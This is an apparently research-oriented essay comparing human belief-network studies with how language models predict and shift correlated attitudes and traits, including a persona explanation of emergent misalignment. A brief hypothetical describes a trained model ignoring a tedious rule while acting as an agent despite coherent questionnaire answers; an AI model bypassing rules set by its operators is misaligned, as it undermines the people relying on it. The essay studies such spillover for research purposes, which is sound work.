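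*Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems* (Brandt and Morgan, 2021) separated correlations across people from correlations within people, using Dutch and American surveys that followed the same people for six months to ten years. Most of the variation in political beliefs came from lasting differences between people. Correlations across people were larger than those within people, and some had the opposite sign. A one-time survey, the usual source of belief networks, mostly captured the pattern across people. In an interview with Grossmann (2022), *How we connect our political beliefs*, Brandt said such correlations show where the divisions in society are, which need not be how the attitudes connect within any one person.

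The pattern across people can still help predict change. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt built their network from one survey of the whole sample, and it predicted which attitudes would change most. The network may predict how people respond on average without predicting how any particular person will.

Brandt maps one person's links by asking about them directly. Participants imagine supporting one policy and rate how likely they would then be to support another, for roughly 70 to 100 pairs. People tended to hold similar positions on issues they saw as connected. The links can change quickly. When Brandt told participants that a party supported an unfamiliar farm subsidy, they came to see the subsidy as linked to that party and to almost every other attitude he measured.

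Cassario and Brandt (2024), in *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems*, used this task in four studies with about 2,500 Americans. On average, attitudes towards the two parties had the strongest links to everything else, but about a third of participants had a policy or a value at the centre instead. For example, one participant linked many issues to the Democratic Party, and another linked them to equality. More central attitudes were also more stable over the following weeks. Cassario and Brandt acknowledge that they did not test whether the links are causal.

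The task may partly measure what people know about politics. Grossmann asked whether participants were reporting their own links or what they saw around them, and Brandt thought it was probably a mix. In the earlier studies, some participants rated an unspecified other person's attitudes instead of their own, and the measure worked just as well.

Hunter and colleagues used correlations across people, such as the one between honesty and narcissism, to predict changes in a single model. The way traits change together within one person seems a closer counterpart, but there is much less evidence about that. However, a language model learns from text by a vast number of people, so it has plenty of opportunity to learn which traits distinguish one writer from another. If training makes the model play a different character, as the persona explanation holds, its traits should shift as if one person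 had replaced another, and the pattern across people would be the better forecast. The pattern within a person should do better if training instead alters one trait of a character that otherwise stays the same. Traits for which the two patterns differ would therefore make a good test of the persona explanation.

### Knowing the human pattern

Language models can predict fairly well which opinions go together. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) asked 376 Americans how far they agreed with 64 statements on many subjects. They then gave GPT-4o a person's answer to one statement and asked it to predict that person's answer to another, for every pair of statements and every possible answer. The correlations between statements in GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the human ones at 0.77. Among pairs with dissimilar wording, the figure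 was still 0.72, so the model wasn't relying only on similar words. For example, people who wanted the government to prioritise climate change also tended to think that more guns are bad for society (a correlation of 0.58), though the two statements have little in common on the surface.

GPT-4o exaggerated the pattern. The human correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, with most in the middle, whereas the model's clustered near −1 and 1. Part of this comes from the method, because each of the model's correlations is calculated from five predictions, one for each possible first answer. If the model predicted 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 as the first answer went from 1 to 5, the correlation would be 0.95, even though the predictions are cautious. Real people with the same first answer give many different second answers, which lowers the human correlations.

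*Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales* (Hommel and Arslan, 2025) also reports that models capture the general pattern, by inferring from the text of psychological questions alone how the answers correlate.

Predicting individuals is harder. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine small open models predict whether users of a debating website would agree with a statement. On a 100-point measure of accuracy, the models averaged 50.5 with no information about the user, 56.5 when given the user's earlier opinions, and 57.8 when given demographic details too. The best model reached 63.5. These models had at most 14 billion weights, so larger ones might do better. But the contrast with GPT-4o's 0.77 is what we would expect if models have mainly learned the pattern across people,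 which leaves much about any one person unexplained.

A model that has learned the static pattern may still not change as people do. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 people. Each person had rated a statement about immigration or energy, seen other participants' ratings, and had a chance to revise their own. The models went through the same steps while playing these people. They changed their ratings more than the people had, and their changes correlated only weakly with the people's changes.

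The models also usually conformed more than the people did. Among the people, the gap between a person's rating and the average rating they saw correlated at about 0.32 with the change in their rating. The correlation was higher in 11 of the 12 models, often around 0.5, and about zero in the other, a small Qwen model. Some of the difference may arise because the models were playing people from short profiles, which leave out most of what makes a person stubborn.

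### From answers to conduct

Suppose a model has been trained to favour tradition and is then asked on a questionnaire how much obedience matters. It could rate obedience highly just because it has learned that traditional people usually value it. The same model might still ignore a tedious rule when it works as an agent. In that case, the questionnaire would show coherent spillover that is absent from the model's behaviour.

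A model's answers can also depend heavily on details of the test, such as the random tokens and the request for a Python string in the experiments on emergent misalignment. Different models state different opinions even when they play the same people. Proma and colleagues found that models trained to reason before answering most often disagreed strongly with the statements, while most other models favoured the middle of the scale. A shift on one questionnaire with one wording is therefore weak evidence that a value has changed.

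A questionnaire can also miss a change in behavior. After Wu and colleagues instilled a core belief in models, questionnaires detected only the belief's tone. A developer could not have predicted from them that models trained on "incapable", in particular, would choose "I don't know" more often.

Models are also poor at predicting how training on one trait will affect their others. Hunter and colleagues asked each model whether training it on one trait would raise, lower or not affect another, which resembles Brandt's task for people. The models predicted the direction correctly 60% of the time, slightly less often than Claude Opus 5.5 did when predicting for them (64%). Asking a model how its values are connected therefore can't replace changing one value and measuring the others.

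People's beliefs don't perfectly predict their conduct either, and models can overstate the connection. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, used three surveys that asked people whether they believed false claims and whether they would share them. Belief and willingness to share correlated at 0.61 for claims about health, 0.42 for climate change and 0.34 for pandemic politics. Models that answered as the same respondents produced stronger correlations. They also gave too much weight to the respondents' attitudes and habits and little weight to who those people talked to. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate, since people also share things to amuse others or to show which side they are on. A model whose answers are all consistent may therefore be less like a person than one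 whose answers sometimes conflict.

### Wanting to appear consistent

People's questionnaire answers have a similar weakness, because respondents may want to look consistent. *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (2023) describes an experiment that changed the order of the questions. People's answers followed their ideology more closely when reminders of what liberals or conservatives are supposed to think came before the policy questions. Coppock and Green's reminder had a similar effect.

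The same article found that a fair number of people with ideologically inconsistent preferences know it. They may have practical reasons for each opinion and see no need to adopt a party's whole set of positions. A researcher who treats the usual left-right pattern as the standard of coherence would count them as confused and someone who merely repeats a party's positions as coherent.

People who want to look consistent could show spillover in a survey even if their non-target attitudes haven't changed. A participant who has just endorsed tradition may rate obedience higher to match, and a model's answers may similarly match earlier ones still in its context. Researchers could reduce this by asking people about the non-targets in what looks like an unrelated survey, and by giving the model each question in a new conversation. They could also measure choices that require giving something up,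 such as part of a payment for people or part of a limited budget for the model. The two tests would still not be quite equal, because people would remember their earlier answers, while the model's would no longer be in its context.
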